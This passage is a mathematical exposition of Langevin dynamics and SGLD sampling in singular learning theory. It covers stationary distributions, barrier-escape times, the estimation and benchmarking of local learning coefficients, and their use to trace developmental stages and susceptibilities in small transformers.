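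If one region has both lower loss and lower $\lambda$ than another, the two main terms of the formula make it more probable at every sample size, so the posterior has no transition from the other region into it. A training stage in which both loss and $\lambda$ fall is therefore a counterexample to the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, unless constant terms reverse the ranking at small $n$. Carroll and colleagues note that the same difficulty arises for grokking, in which a network that has memorised its training data later learns a general rule, and suggest that the lower-order terms could explain it.

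## Langevin dynamics, a training process that samples the distribution

For one kind of training, the link between the dynamics and the posterior is exact. If we add Gaussian noise of the right size to gradient descent and take very small steps, the Boltzmann distribution over loss is the stationary distribution of the weights. In continuous time this process is called Langevin dynamics, after a model of a particle moving through a fluid:

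$$dW = -\nabla L(W)\,dt + \sqrt{2T}\,dB.$$

Here $T$ is a temperature and $B$ is Brownian motion, the continuous version of a random walk. Over a short time $\Delta t$, the weights move down the gradient by $\nabla L\,\Delta t$, and independent Gaussian noise of variance $2T\Delta t$ is added to each one.

### Why the stationary distribution is exp(−L/T)

Imagine a large number of independent runs, and let $p(w,t)$ be their density in weight space at time $t$. Two flows change this density. The gradient carries runs downhill with velocity $-\nabla L$, which gives a flow of $-p\nabla L$. The noise spreads runs from crowded places to emptier ones, which gives a flow of $-T\nabla p$. Since runs neither appear nor vanish, the density at a point changes only through the net flow into it:

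$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial t} = \nabla\cdot\bigl(p\,\nabla L + T\,\nabla p\bigr).$$

This is the Fokker–Planck equation. For $p = e^{-L/T}/Z$, the gradient is $\nabla p = -p\nabla L/T$, so $T\nabla p = -p\nabla L$ and the bracket is zero. The two flows cancel at every point, and the density does not change over time.

Zero flow is a stronger property than stationarity, because runs can circulate while the density stays constant. *Kramers' law* (Berglund, 2011), a review of how long such processes take to cross between minima, states zero flow as detailed balance, meaning that in the stationary state, runs move from any point $x$ to any point $y$ as often as from $y$ to $x$.

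Setting $T = 1/(n\beta)$ and replacing $L$ by $L_n - T\log\varphi$ gives the full Boltzmann distribution, with stationary density proportional to $\varphi(w)\,e^{-n\beta L_n(w)}$. If the prior $\varphi$ is a Gaussian centred on zero, the extra term is a multiple of $\lVert w\rVert^2$, the penalty known as weight decay.

### What the proof requires

The cancellation requires the noise to have the same strength in every direction. Suppose $L = \frac12(w_1^2+w_2^2)$, but the noise has temperature $T_1$ along $w_1$ and $T_2$ along $w_2$. The weights then settle into independent Gaussians with variances $T_1$ and $T_2$. Two settings with the same loss can have quite different densities, so the stationary distribution is no longer a function of the loss. If the noise covariance is a known constant matrix, multiplying the gradient by the same matrix fixes this. Welling and Teh (2011) use this method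 in *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* to speed up sampling when some directions are much steeper than others.

The noise must also be independent of position. In *Shape Matters*, HaoChen, Lee and colleagues (2020) illustrate the effect of position-dependent noise with a random walk that has no loss. A number $v$ starts at 1, and each step multiplies it by $1+\eta$ or $1-\eta$ with equal probability. Its mean stays at 1, but $v$ almost always ends up near zero because the steps shrink as $v$ does. With $\eta = 0.1$, the typical value after 1,000 steps is $(1.1\times0.9)^{500}$, or about 0.007. Such noise concentrates probability where the noise is weak, whatever the loss is there. The batch noise of ordinary SGD varies across directions and depends on position, and *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) concludes that simple thermal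 relaxation is generally a poor description of training.

Real algorithms take steps of finite size, which introduces an error. For a loss of $\frac12aw^2$, a noisy gradient step is $w \leftarrow (1-\eta a)w + \sqrt{2\eta T}\,\xi$, with $\xi$ a standard Gaussian. Requiring the variance to be the same before and after the step gives

$$\text{variance} = \frac{T}{a}\cdot\frac{1}{1-\eta a/2},$$

where the correct value is $T/a$. The variance is 5% too large at $\eta a = 0.1$ and twice too large at $\eta a = 1$. At $\eta a \ge 2$ the weights diverge. A learning rate can therefore be accurate in the flat directions of a network and badly wrong in the steep ones.

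Finally, $e^{-L/T}$ must have a finite integral, and flat valleys that extend to infinity can prevent this. In the two-weight model with a flat prior on the whole plane, integrating over $w_2$ at fixed $w_1$ gives a multiple of $1/|w_1|$. Integrating that from $w_1 = 1$ to $w_1 = R$ gives a multiple of $\log R$, which grows without bound as $R$ increases. The valley along $w_2 = 0$ narrows too slowly for the integral to be finite, so there is no stationary probability distribution, and runs drift further and further out along the valleys.

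HaoChen and colleagues prove that the same thing happens in a larger model, $f(x) = \sum_i v_i^2x_i$, fitted to $n$ examples with $d$ weights. If the true weights are all zero and $n \le d/3$, the integral is infinite at every temperature, with probability at least 0.9 over the choice of data. The $n$ examples fix only $n$ combinations of the squares $v_i^2$, so the loss is constant on a set of $d-n$ dimensions. With the squares as coordinates, the volume element decreases with distance $r$ as $r^{-d/2}$, which is too slow for the integral over $d-n$ dimensions to be finite. In their simulation with 100 weights, adding Gaussian noise to gradient descent made the weights diverge.

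Limiting the weights to a bounded region makes the integral finite, as does weight decay, but the choice of region affects the resulting probabilities. At $n\beta = 10^6$, widening the two-weight model's square region from half-width 1 to 100 puts 54% of the probability outside the original square. HaoChen and colleagues explain their result similarly: the solution with all weights at zero is the flattest, but solutions that are only slightly sharper and predict badly occupy a far larger volume.

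### The SGLD algorithm

Langevin dynamics needs the gradient over all $n$ examples at each step. Welling and Teh proposed using a random batch instead, and called the method stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). One update has four parts:

1. Draw a random batch of $B$ examples and average their gradients to get $g$, an estimate of $\nabla L_n(w)$.
2. Subtract $\frac{1}{n\beta}\nabla\log\varphi(w)$ from $g$ to include the prior.
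3. Multiply the result by the learning rate $\eta$ and subtract it from the weights.
4. Draw an independent standard Gaussian number for each weight, multiply it by $\sqrt{2\eta/(n\beta)}$ and add it to that weight.

As a formula,

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\Bigl(g - \frac{1}{n\beta}\nabla\log\varphi(w)\Bigr) + \sqrt{\frac{2\eta}{n\beta}}\;\xi.$$

Without the last term this would be ordinary SGD with a penalty from the prior.

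Batch sampling also adds noise, and the method works because small steps make that noise negligible. If the gradients of single examples have variance $s^2$ in some direction, the batch adds variance $\eta^2s^2/B$ per step, and the Gaussian noise adds $2\eta/(n\beta)$. The ratio of batch variance to Gaussian variance is $\eta n\beta s^2/(2B)$, which is proportional to $\eta$. For $n = 50{,}000$, $\beta = 1$, $B = 100$ and $s^2 = 1$, the ratio is 25 at a learning rate of 0.1 and 0.0025 at $10^{-5}$. At the larger rate, the Gaussian noise has little effect and the run behaves like SGD.

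Welling and Teh therefore let the learning rate decrease during a run. The step sizes must add up to infinity, so that the weights can reach any region, and their squares must have a finite sum. The run starts as optimisation, with batch noise dominating, and gradually becomes sampling. They tested SGLD on a model with two parameters and 100 data points, whose posterior had two peaks. It reproduced this posterior accurately after a million steps, or 10,000 passes over the data with a batch size of one.

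Teh, Thiery and Vollmer (2014), in *Consistency and fluctuations for stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics*, proved that averages along such a run converge to the correct posterior averages under verifiable conditions. The best schedule shrinks the step size as $k^{-1/3}$ after $k$ steps, more slowly than Welling and Teh's condition on the squares allows. The error then falls as $k^{-1/3}$, compared with $k^{-1/2}$ for standard Monte Carlo methods, so ten times the accuracy takes a thousand times as many steps. Researchers in singular learning theory mostly use SGLD to explore the neighbourhood of a trained network, which is much easier than sampling the whole posterior.

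### The time needed to reach the stationary distribution

A process can have the right stationary distribution and still take impractically long to reach it. In the one-weight model with excess loss $(w+1)^2(w-1)^4$, for example, the loss between the perfect fits at $-1$ and $1$ rises to 1.40 at $w = -1/3$. A run that starts at $-1$ can reach the other minimum only if the noise pushes it over this barrier.

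Kramers' law, the subject of Berglund's review, gives the average time that this takes at low temperature. For a minimum at $a$ and a barrier with its top at $z$,

$$E[\tau] \approx \frac{2\pi}{\sqrt{L''(a)\,|L''(z)|}}\;e^{(L(z)-L(a))/T}.$$

In the example, $L''(-1) = 32$ and $L''(-1/3) \approx -9.5$, so the factor in front is about 0.36. With $T = 1/(n\beta)$, the times are as follows.

| $n\beta$ | Average time to leave $w=-1$ | Stationary probability near $w=-1$ |
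|---|---|---|
| 10 | $4.5\times10^5$ | 16% |
| 20 | $5.7\times10^{11}$ | 14% |
| 100 | $4\times10^{60}$ | 10% |

At a learning rate of 0.001, the time in the top row corresponds to 450 million steps, but the run spreads out within its own well, where the curvature is high, in only about 30 steps. After a hundred steps its loss fluctuates around a constant level, and one cannot tell from the record of the run that it has missed 84% of the probability.

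Running for somewhat less than the average escape time does not solve the problem either. Berglund reports a theorem of Day that the time to escape from a single well is nearly exponentially distributed when the noise is weak. A run lasting a hundredth of the average escape time thus has about a 1% chance of escaping.

Detailed balance also ties these times to the learning coefficient. Since runs cross the barrier equally often in both directions, they must stay longer in the well with more probability, by exactly the ratio of the two probabilities. At $n\beta = 10$, the average stay near $w = 1$, where $\lambda = 1/4$, is about five times as long as near $w = -1$, where $\lambda = 1/2$. Wang and Zhu (2026), in *An Eyring-Kramers Formula for Singular Wells*, prove a general version for $d$ weights and two separate sets of perfect fits, each of which may contain crossings and other singular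 points. If the lowest route between them goes over a single ordinary saddle of height $h$, the average time to leave a set with learning coefficient $\lambda$ and multiplicity $m$ is

$$E[\tau] \approx C\,T^{\lambda-d/2}\,\bigl(\log\tfrac1T\bigr)^{m-1}e^{h/T}.$$

The volume law gives a probability mass in the well proportional to $T^\lambda(\log\frac1T)^{m-1}$. The flow over the saddle is proportional to $T^{d/2}e^{-h/T}$, and dividing the mass by this flow gives the time to escape the well. Wang and Zhu make every weight periodic, like an angle, to avoid infinite valleys.

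The time to go from one set to the other depends on the learning coefficient of the set the run leaves, not that of its destination, so a smaller $\lambda$ keeps a run in a set longer without helping it get there. At low temperature the factor $e^{h/T}$ is far larger than any power of $T$, so for a barrier of fixed height $h$ the run may never leave either set in practice.

General guarantees for SGLD have the same weakness. *Non-Convex Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (Raginsky, Rakhlin and Telgarsky, 2017) bounds the distance between the distribution of the weights after $k$ steps and the Boltzmann distribution. The influence of the starting point decays exponentially with the total time $k\eta$, while the error from batches and finite steps accumulates. Running for long enough with a small enough learning rate and large enough batches makes both small. The bound requires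 that far from the origin the gradient always pushes the weights inward, which weight decay ensures if the original loss has bounded slope. It also requires bounded curvature. The two-weight model violates this because its curvature grows as $2w_1^2$ along the line $w_2=0$, and at a learning rate of 0.01 the steps become unstable beyond $|w_1| = 10$.

The required time in Raginsky and colleagues' general bound grows exponentially with both the inverse temperature and the number of weights, so the bound has no practical value for a network with a million weights. They suggest that the dependence on the number of weights might disappear for losses with helpful structure, but they use earlier results on barriers to show that the dependence on inverse temperature is unavoidable when the loss has several separate minima.

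Starting at a high temperature and cooling slowly can speed up the search for low-loss points. *Learning Rate Decay Can Exponentially Accelerate SGD for Global Optimization* (Ozgul, Herman and colleagues, 2026) studies gradient descent with Gaussian noise whose temperature is half the learning rate. The losses it considers are sums of terms that each involve only a few coordinates, possibly after a rotation, such as a separate double well for each coordinate. The time to find a near-optimal point grows exponentially with the number of coordinates when the learning rate is small and fixed, but only polynomially when it follows a suitable decreasing schedule, because each stage then starts from a distribution already close to the one it needs to reach. The proof relies on the loss splitting into small independent parts, which neural network losses do not do, and no schedule can be fast for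 every loss.

Some researchers apply this theory of barriers to SGD. *Generalization in Learning* (2026) describes SGD by the Langevin and Fokker–Planck equations, and *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) assigns it a temperature proportional to $\eta/B$. If that is right, the logarithm of the escape time should grow linearly with $B/\eta$. In one of that paper's experiments, with a learning rate of 0.08 and a batch size of 64, a network stayed in one state for about 1,500 passes over the data and then moved to another, and its test error fell sharply. Such a delay fits an escape over a barrier, although a process can also linger near a saddle with no barrier to cross.

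### Motion along a connected set of minima

Barriers matter when the good solutions are disconnected. In a large network, good solutions often form connected sets where the weights can move without raising the loss. Gradient descent without noise stops when it reaches such a set, but Langevin noise keeps the weights moving along it. Larsson asks where they go when the temperature is low.

Larsson holds the noise fixed and strengthens the gradient instead. In the notation used here, with $V$ for a loss whose minimum is zero,

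$$dX = -n\beta\,\nabla V(X)\,dt + \sqrt2\,dB.$$

This is the earlier Langevin equation with time measured in longer units. One unit corresponds to $n\beta/\eta$ steps of SGLD, which is roughly how long the noise takes to move the weights a distance of order one along a flat valley. This time grows in proportion to $n\beta$, whereas the time to cross a barrier grows exponentially.

The worked example is $V = x_1^{2k_1}x_2^{2k_2}$ with positive integers $k_1$ and $k_2$. Its zero set is the two axes. Suppose the process starts on the $x_1$-axis, away from the origin. The strong gradient confines $x_2$ to a narrow range of width about $(n\beta)^{-1/(2k_2)}$, where it fluctuates very quickly while $x_1$ hardly changes. We can therefore treat $x_1$ as constant, let $x_2$ reach its own stationary distribution, and average over that distribution.

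The gradient pushes $x_1$ with a force of

$$-n\beta\,\frac{\partial V}{\partial x_1} = -\frac{2k_1}{x_1}\,n\beta V.$$

The average excess loss across the valley is $1/(2k_2)$ divided by the inverse temperature, as before, so we can replace $n\beta V$ by $1/(2k_2)$. This leaves

$$dX_1 \approx -\frac{k_1}{k_2}\,\frac{1}{X_1}\,dt + \sqrt2\,dB_1.$$

The process drifts towards the crossing, even though the loss is exactly zero all along the axis, because the noise keeps $x_2$ slightly off the axis, where the loss decreases towards the crossing. The strength of the noise does not appear in the result because a lower temperature keeps $x_2$ closer to the axis but also makes the gradient stronger relative to the noise, and the two effects cancel.

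The drift is proportional to $1/x_1$, so it becomes very strong near the crossing. Whether it overcomes the random motion depends on $k_1/k_2$. By stochastic calculus, the expected value of $X_1^2$ changes at the constant rate $2(1-k_1/k_2)$. The $2$ comes from the noise, which on its own would spread the process out, and the $-2k_1/k_2$ comes from the drift.

| Loss | Starting line | $\lambda$ on the line | Drift | Expected change in squared distance per unit time |
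|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1^4x_2^2$ | $x_1$-axis | 1/2 | $-2/x_1$ | $-2$ |
| $x_1^4x_2^2$ | $x_2$-axis | 1/4 | $-1/(2x_2)$ | $+1$ |
| $x_1^2x_2^2$ | either axis | 1/2 | $-1/x_1$ or $-1/x_2$ | 0 |

If $k_1 > k_2$, as in $x_1^4x_2^2$, a process on the $x_1$-axis drifts toward the crossing and reaches it. From a distance of 1, this takes half a unit of time on average. The process then moves onto the $x_2$-axis, which has the smaller learning coefficient, and in the limit of zero temperature it never leaves that axis. It continues to move along the $x_2$-axis in both directions. The drift there also points toward the crossing but is too weak to keep the process there, so it passes through and moves away again.

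If $k_1 = k_2$, as in the two-weight model, both axes have the same learning coefficient and the expected squared distance stays constant. The process still reaches the crossing, because the random changes in the squared distance shrink with the distance. Half of the runs that start at distance 1 reach it within about 0.36 units of time. In the zero-temperature limit, runs that reach the crossing stay there permanently. The crossing has the same $\lambda$ as the axes but a higher multiplicity, $m = 2$.

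These times are long for training, since 0.36 units correspond to 36 million steps at $n\beta = 10^6$ and a learning rate of 0.01. At that temperature, the Boltzmann distribution still has most of its probability outside the central square of half-width 0.1, so a run must keep leaving the crossing and coming back. The limit describes what happens if the temperature goes to zero while the time in Larsson's units stays fixed.

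### The general result and its limits

For a general analytic loss, Larsson divides the zero-loss set into strata, each of which contains all the points with the same $\lambda$ and $m$. A stratum is deeper if its $\lambda$ is smaller or, for equal $\lambda$, if its $m$ is larger. The theorem concerns the quantity

$$\mathcal E(f,g) = \int \nabla f\cdot\nabla g\;e^{-n\beta V}\,dx,$$

called a Dirichlet form. Its values for all suitable functions $f$ and $g$ determine the Langevin process completely. Larsson takes functions that are zero near any deeper strata and vary only along the stratum in question. After multiplication by $(n\beta)^\lambda(\log n\beta)^{1-m}$, the form converges to a similar integral over the stratum alone. The limit is again the Dirichlet form of a random process, one that moves continuously within the stratum until it meets a deeper one or leaves the region under study.

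Together, these processes suggest that Langevin dynamics at low temperature moves through deeper and deeper strata and ends in the deepest one it can reach from its starting point without leaving the zero-loss set. This differs from what the Boltzmann distribution favours, because that distribution depends on all regions, whether or not a path of zero loss connects them. If the most degenerate solutions lie beyond a barrier, a run takes exponentially long to reach them, by Kramers' law.

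Weight decay adds a pull towards the origin but does not change the strata. Only the part of this pull along the current stratum matters. As the parameters approach a deeper stratum, a drift like the one in the example grows without limit and outweighs the pull.

Larsson identifies a candidate for the limiting process but does not prove that the Langevin process converges to it. Convergence of Dirichlet forms on selected functions is weaker than weak convergence, in which the probabilities of whole paths approach those of the limit. Larsson also does not prove that the processes on different strata can be joined into one. The argument assumes an analytic loss and noise that is equal in all directions, and Larsson notes that the method does not readily extend to more general noise.

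The loss in this theorem is also the empirical loss on a fixed dataset, whereas the coefficients in Watanabe's free energy formula belong to the population loss. The two losses can have different strata. In the two-weight model with noisy data, the empirical minima form a hyperbola with no crossing, so $\lambda = 1/2$ and $m = 1$ at every point on it. The same averaging argument gives a drift along each branch towards the point nearest the origin, because the valley is widest there. But the drift falls to zero at that point instead of growing without limit, so the process spends more time near it without being trapped. Larsson leaves open how to connect the strata of the empirical loss with those of the population loss.

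## Sampling around a trained network to measure its degeneracy

Langevin dynamics may never cross the barriers in a large network's loss, but it can explore the region around a single solution. The Boltzmann distribution is therefore useful for measuring degeneracy even if SGD does not sample from it. After training with SGD reaches parameters $w^*$, a second run starts at $w^*$ with Langevin noise added, and the rise in its loss gives an estimate of the learning coefficient there.

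### The local posterior

The local learning coefficient $\lambda(w^*)$ is the exponent in the volume law for a small ball around $w^*$. The ball must contain no weights with a lower population loss than $w^*$, and none with the same loss but a smaller exponent. As *Almost Bayesian* (2025) notes, enlarging the ball cannot raise the coefficient, because a region's coefficient is the smallest among its lowest-loss points.

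A sampler that takes random steps cannot easily stay inside a ball with a hard edge. In *The Local Learning Coefficient*, Lau and colleagues therefore replace the edge with a Gaussian tether:

$$p(w|w^*) \propto \exp\Bigl(-n\beta L_n(w) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w-w^*\rVert^2\Bigr).$$

This local posterior is the Boltzmann distribution with a Gaussian prior of variance $1/\gamma$ for each weight. The prior serves only to keep the sampler near $w^*$. It does not express a belief held before seeing the data, because its centre comes from training.

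### From average loss to learning coefficient

At inverse temperature $n\beta$, the average excess loss is close to $\lambda/(n\beta)$. Solving for $\lambda$ gives the estimator

$$\hat\lambda(w^*) = n\beta\,\bigl(E[L_n(w)] - L_n(w^*)\bigr),$$

where $E$ is the average over the local posterior. In degenerate surroundings the sampler finds many weights with low loss, so the average rises only a little.

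The usual choice of inverse temperature is $\beta = 1/\log n$, from Watanabe's information criterion. At this value, the average of $nL_n$ approximates the free energy, $nL_n(w^*) + \lambda\log n$. Subtracting $nL_n(w^*)$ from the average and dividing by $\log n$ gives the estimator above.

A regular model that contains the true distribution illustrates why $\beta = 1$ would not work. Let $w^*$ minimise the population loss and $\hat w$ the training loss. The sampled $nL_n$ exceeds $nL_n(\hat w)$ by $d/(2\beta)$ on average. But $nL_n(w^*)$ also exceeds it, by $d/2$ on average, because $\hat w$ has adapted to the noise in the data. The expected estimate is therefore

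$$\beta\left(\frac{d}{2\beta} - \frac d2\right) = \frac d2\,(1-\beta).$$

At $\beta = 1$ this is zero, however many weights the model has. At $\beta = 1/\log n$ with a million examples, it is 93% of the correct value. For singular models that contain the true distribution, Watanabe proves that the main random error in the estimate has a standard deviation below $\sqrt{\lambda/(2\log n)}$ for large $n$. This bound is about 3 when $\lambda = 200$ and there are 100,000 examples.

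In practice the estimator uses trained weights for $w^*$, and training has already lowered $L_n(w^*)$, which pushes the estimate up. Two alternatives avoid the reference loss. One, due to Watanabe, samples at two temperatures and divides the difference in the average $nL_n$ by the difference in $1/\beta$. The other uses the variance of $n\beta L_n$, which is also close to $\lambda$ for large $n\beta$. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (2026) develops this second version and tests it on the losses $u^2$ and $u^2v^2$, with an unknown constant and random measurement errors added. The errors inflate the variance, so the method has to correct for them.

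Watanabe's theorem assumes a bounded set of weights, so it does not cover the tethered version. Lau and colleagues conjecture that this version recovers $\lambda(w^*)$ for suitable $\gamma$, but do not prove it.

### The procedure and its settings

A measurement has six steps:

1. Train the network and compute $L_n(w^*)$.
2. Choose $\beta$, the tether strength $\gamma$, the step size, the batch size, and the number and length of the sampling runs, called chains.
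3. Start each chain at $w^*$ and run SGLD, with the tether as the prior.
4. Discard the first part of the chain, during which the loss is still rising.
5. Average the batch losses over the rest. SGLD computes them anyway to obtain its gradients.
6. Subtract $L_n(w^*)$ and multiply by $n\beta$. The spread between chains indicates the sampling error.

Suppose a network with 10,000 weights is trained on $n = 100{,}000$ examples. Then $\beta = 1/\log n \approx 0.087$ and $n\beta \approx 8{,}690$. If the loss is 0.500 at $w^*$ and averages 0.523 along the chain, the estimate of $\lambda$ is $8{,}690\times0.023$, or about 200. A regular model of this size would have $\lambda = 5{,}000$, and its sampled loss would average about 1.08.

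Published settings differ widely. In the table, the step size $\varepsilon$ is the variance of the noise that each step adds to a weight. It corresponds to a learning rate of $\varepsilon n\beta/2$.

| Network | Temperature | $\gamma$ | $\varepsilon$ | Chains and steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, 100 million weights (*The Local Learning Coefficient*) | $\beta = 1/\log n$, $n = 10^6$ | 1 | $2\times10^{-8}$ | 1 × 50,000 |
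| Language transformer, 3.3 million weights (*The Local Learning Coefficient*) | $\beta = 1/\log 100$ | 100 | $10^{-3}$ | 20 × 200 |
| Regression transformer, 2.65 million weights (Carroll and colleagues) | $n\beta = 30$ | 0.01 | $5\times10^{-5}$ | 8 × 4,000 |

The step size matters most. If it is too small, the chain does not spread far enough before the run ends, and the estimate is too low. If it is too large, numerical errors raise the estimate or make the loss diverge. Carroll and colleagues plotted the estimate against the step size and looked for a range where the estimate stopped changing. *The Local Learning Coefficient* recommends a check based on Metropolis sampling, which rejects some proposed steps to correct numerical errors. SGLD accepts every step, but one can still compute the probability that Metropolis sampling would have accepted it. The target is an average probability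 between 0.9 and 0.95, and a lower average indicates that the steps are too large.

### How the settings change the answer

If the loss has curvature $h$ in some direction, that direction adds

$$\frac12\cdot\frac{n\beta h}{n\beta h+\gamma}$$

to the expected estimate. This is close to 1/2 for curvatures well above $\gamma/(n\beta)$ and close to zero for those well below. Although $\lambda$ itself is a limit for ever smaller tolerances, the estimate therefore describes the loss at the scale that the settings impose.

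The length of the chain also limits this scale. In the test with 100 million weights, 50,000 steps of variance $2\times10^{-8}$ let a weight drift by about 0.03 along a flat direction, although the tether would have allowed about 1. The chain's length and step size therefore limited how far it explored far more than the tether did. Directions with curvature below about 0.01 did not have time to reach their stationary spread.

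Lau and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 1.86 million weights on handwritten digits 80 times. Their estimates of the local learning coefficient were all around 1,000, compared with about 930,000 for half the number of weights. But the chains had 400 steps, with $\gamma = 100$, so the estimates largely leave out directions with a curvature below about 0.05. An estimate of 1,000 corresponds to about 2,000 directions with a curvature above that. The others may be truly flat or just gently curved.

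A different error occurs where sets of minima cross. For the two-weight model with $w^*$ at the crossing, the exact value of $\lambda$ is 1/2. With the population loss, $n = 10^6$ and $\beta = 1/\log n$, even a perfect sampler would give 0.43 at $\gamma = 1$ and 0.28 at $\gamma = 100$. These estimates are low because of the logarithm in the volume law, and at $\gamma = 1$ the error shrinks only like $1/\log n$. *On the overestimation of widely applicable Bayesian information criterion* (2019) discusses a related problem. The free energy contains the term $-(m-1)\log\log n$, which Watanabe's criterion lacks on average, so the criterion overestimates the free energy even though the estimate of $\lambda$ is too low.

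A negative estimate means the chain reached weights with lower loss than $w^*$. This can happen if the chain escapes into a better region, or if $w^*$ was never a minimum. Suppose the loss falls with slope $s$ in a direction with no curvature. The tether then allows an average drift of $n\beta s/\gamma$, which adds $-(n\beta s)^2/\gamma$ to the estimate. With $n\beta = 8{,}690$ and a slope of only 0.001, this term is about −75 at $\gamma = 1$ and −0.75 at $\gamma = 100$. A stronger tether shrinks the term, but it also hides more of the gently curved directions. Lau and colleagues recommend a $\gamma$ between 1 and 10 in difficult cases, with smaller steps and longer chains.

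Rescaling the layers of a ReLU network leaves $\lambda$ unchanged, but it can make the loss so steep in some directions that SGLD needs tiny steps. Lau and colleagues got the same estimate of $\lambda$ across eight orders of magnitude of rescaling, but only after adjusting each layer's step size by hand. In a real network the sampler has to adjust the step sizes automatically, as did the version Elliott and colleagues used for reinforcement learning.

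### Tests against known values

Deep linear networks allow a direct test of the sampling estimates' accuracy because Aoyagi (2024) derived a formula for their exact learning coefficient. These networks multiply their input by several weight matrices in a row, so they can only compute linear functions, but their loss is still highly degenerate. For two 100 × 100 matrices and a target of zero, the formula gives 3,750, whereas half the number of weights is 10,000.

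Lau and colleagues made 545 measurements on random networks of this kind, with about a thousand to 100 million weights. The data came from a network of the same architecture, so a perfect fit existed. They estimated $\lambda$ at the weights that had generated the data and at weights found by SGD. Both sets of estimates followed the exact values closely across all sizes. Some chains diverged, and Lau and colleagues tuned the settings for each network size, not for each network.

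*Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* separately compares SGLD with a sampler that uses all the data at every step and corrects its numerical errors. On a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 20 neurons, the two samplers' estimates agreed almost exactly for datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples.

In *From Global to Local*, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) found a weakness in the linear test. Aoyagi's formula gives the smallest coefficient among all perfect fits, so it is only a lower bound on the coefficient at a particular fit. In the example with two 100 × 100 matrices, if the first matrix is zero and the second is invertible, the loss is quadratic in the 10,000 entries of the first matrix and flat along changes in the second. The coefficient there is therefore $\lambda = 5{,}000$, and a sampler that returned the formula's value of 3,750 would be wrong.

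Their benchmark uses weight settings whose local learning coefficients are known exactly. For networks of up to 100 million weights, they used the most degenerate settings that fit perfectly. For networks of up to about 10,000 weights, they could also compute the coefficient at less degenerate perfect fits. They compared SGLD with four variants, running 50,000 steps and discarding the first 90%.

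In the large networks, the best samplers were RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD, which adapt the step size separately for each weight. They were accurate over a wider range of step sizes and more often ranked the networks in the right order. Plain SGLD could also be accurate on average, but only at step sizes where many of its chains diverged. Hitchcock and Hoogland prefer RMSPropSGLD because it fails visibly, with sudden spikes in the loss, while AdamSGLD deteriorates gradually.

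The samplers ranked differently on the small networks, where two with momentum, SGHMC and SGNHT, did best across both kinds of weights. Plain SGLD's estimates were too low at the most degenerate weights, while the two adaptive samplers' estimates were too high at the less degenerate ones. These errors could distort a comparison over training if the network's degeneracy changes.

No theorem explains why any of these samplers work on deep linear networks. With $N$ layers, the loss is a polynomial of degree $2N$ in the weights, so for $N \ge 2$ its gradient grows faster than the convergence proofs for SGLD allow. Earlier results show that the basic discretised Langevin algorithm diverges when gradients grow this fast. Hitchcock and Hoogland conclude that the open problem is what determines the region a finite chain explores. They also caution that linear networks lack some kinds of degeneracy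 that other models can have.

### Estimates over the training of transformers

No exact values exist for transformers, so researchers compare estimates made with the same settings at different points in training. Hoogland and colleagues did this for a language model with about 3 million weights and a regression transformer with about 50,000. They smoothed the curve of $\hat\lambda$ against the logarithm of training time and divided training at the points where the curve briefly levelled off. They then looked for changes in each network's behaviour.

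| Network | Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 0–900 | Predicts the next token from the current one |
| Language | 900–6,500 | Uses word position and learns common short sequences |
| Language | 6,500–8,500 | Some attention heads begin to look at the previous token; $\hat\lambda$ falls |
| Language | 8,500–17,000 | Other heads learn to continue sequences that appeared earlier in the text |
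| Regression | 0–1,000 | Predicts close to zero, the best guess without context |
| Regression | 1,000–40,000 | Learns to infer the task from earlier examples |
| Regression | 40,000–320,000 | Improves on typical inputs but gets worse on unusually large ones; $\hat\lambda$ falls in two stages |

An attention head is a unit that copies information from earlier tokens. Heads that look back one token and heads that continue repeated sequences work together as an induction circuit, which other researchers had already identified. The two kinds of head appear in neighbouring stages of training, although Hoogland and colleagues set the stage boundaries without using information about attention. In the regression transformer, statistics of the Hessian did not show such clear boundaries.

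The match is imperfect because each network also had a fifth stage in which the paper reports no significant change. Repeated runs with other random seeds gave similar stages. The paper notes that a causal link between degeneracy and structure has yet to be established. The estimator also assumes that the network is at a minimum, which it has not reached in the middle of training. With a strong enough tether, the estimates were stable throughout training, but stability alone does not prove that they equal the coefficient of a nearby minimum.

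The choice of sampler can affect such curves. Hitchcock and Hoogland measured single attention heads in a four-layer language model by varying only that head's weights. RMSPropSGLD gave consistent curves over training, but SGLD did not. When the step size was too large, SGLD could return plausible but inaccurate values without warning.

### Linking data to parts of the network

The same samples can also reveal how the local posterior would respond to different data. Let $q$ be the training distribution and shift it slightly towards another distribution $q'$, so that a fraction $h$ of the examples comes from $q'$. The population loss becomes $L + h(L'-L)$, where $L'$ is the loss on $q'$. For any quantity $\phi(w)$, differentiating its average under the local posterior built from this loss gives

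$$\frac{d}{dh}E_h[\phi]\Big|_{h=0} = -n\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}(\phi,\,L'-L).$$

Dividing by $n\beta$ gives the susceptibility, which *Structural Inference* (2025) introduces as a tool for studying language models. The covariance uses only samples from the original posterior, so one can predict the response without retraining.

To study one attention head, researchers take $\phi$ to be the excess loss when only that head's weights vary. They can then compute a susceptibility for every token in its context by replacing $L'$ with the loss on that token. If disturbing the head raises the overall loss and raises the token's loss even more, the susceptibility is negative, and the head's current weights help predict the token. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) shows that these susceptibilities average to zero over the training distribution, so each is proportional to the effect of giving that token slightly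 more weight in the data.

*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) applies this to a model with 3 million weights and 16 attention heads. Each token in context gets a list of 16 susceptibilities, one per head. The paper projects these lists onto a plane and colours each point by the kind of pattern its token belongs to. The points form a long, banded shape, which the paper calls a rainbow serpent. *Patterning* (2026) reverses the method to find which change in the data would produce a desired change in structure. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) uses it to reduce biases in reward models, the networks that score answers during language model training.

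Susceptibilities predict how the posterior near $w^*$ would shift only under small changes in the data. A network retrained by SGD could respond differently or end up in a different region of parameter space. Sampling may also miss some features of the data. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) proves that if two data distributions give nearly the same gradients near $w^*$, chains run on each with the same added noise stay close together with high probability. An estimate of $\lambda$ then cannot be used to determine which of the two the network was trained on.

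### What a measured coefficient says about SGD

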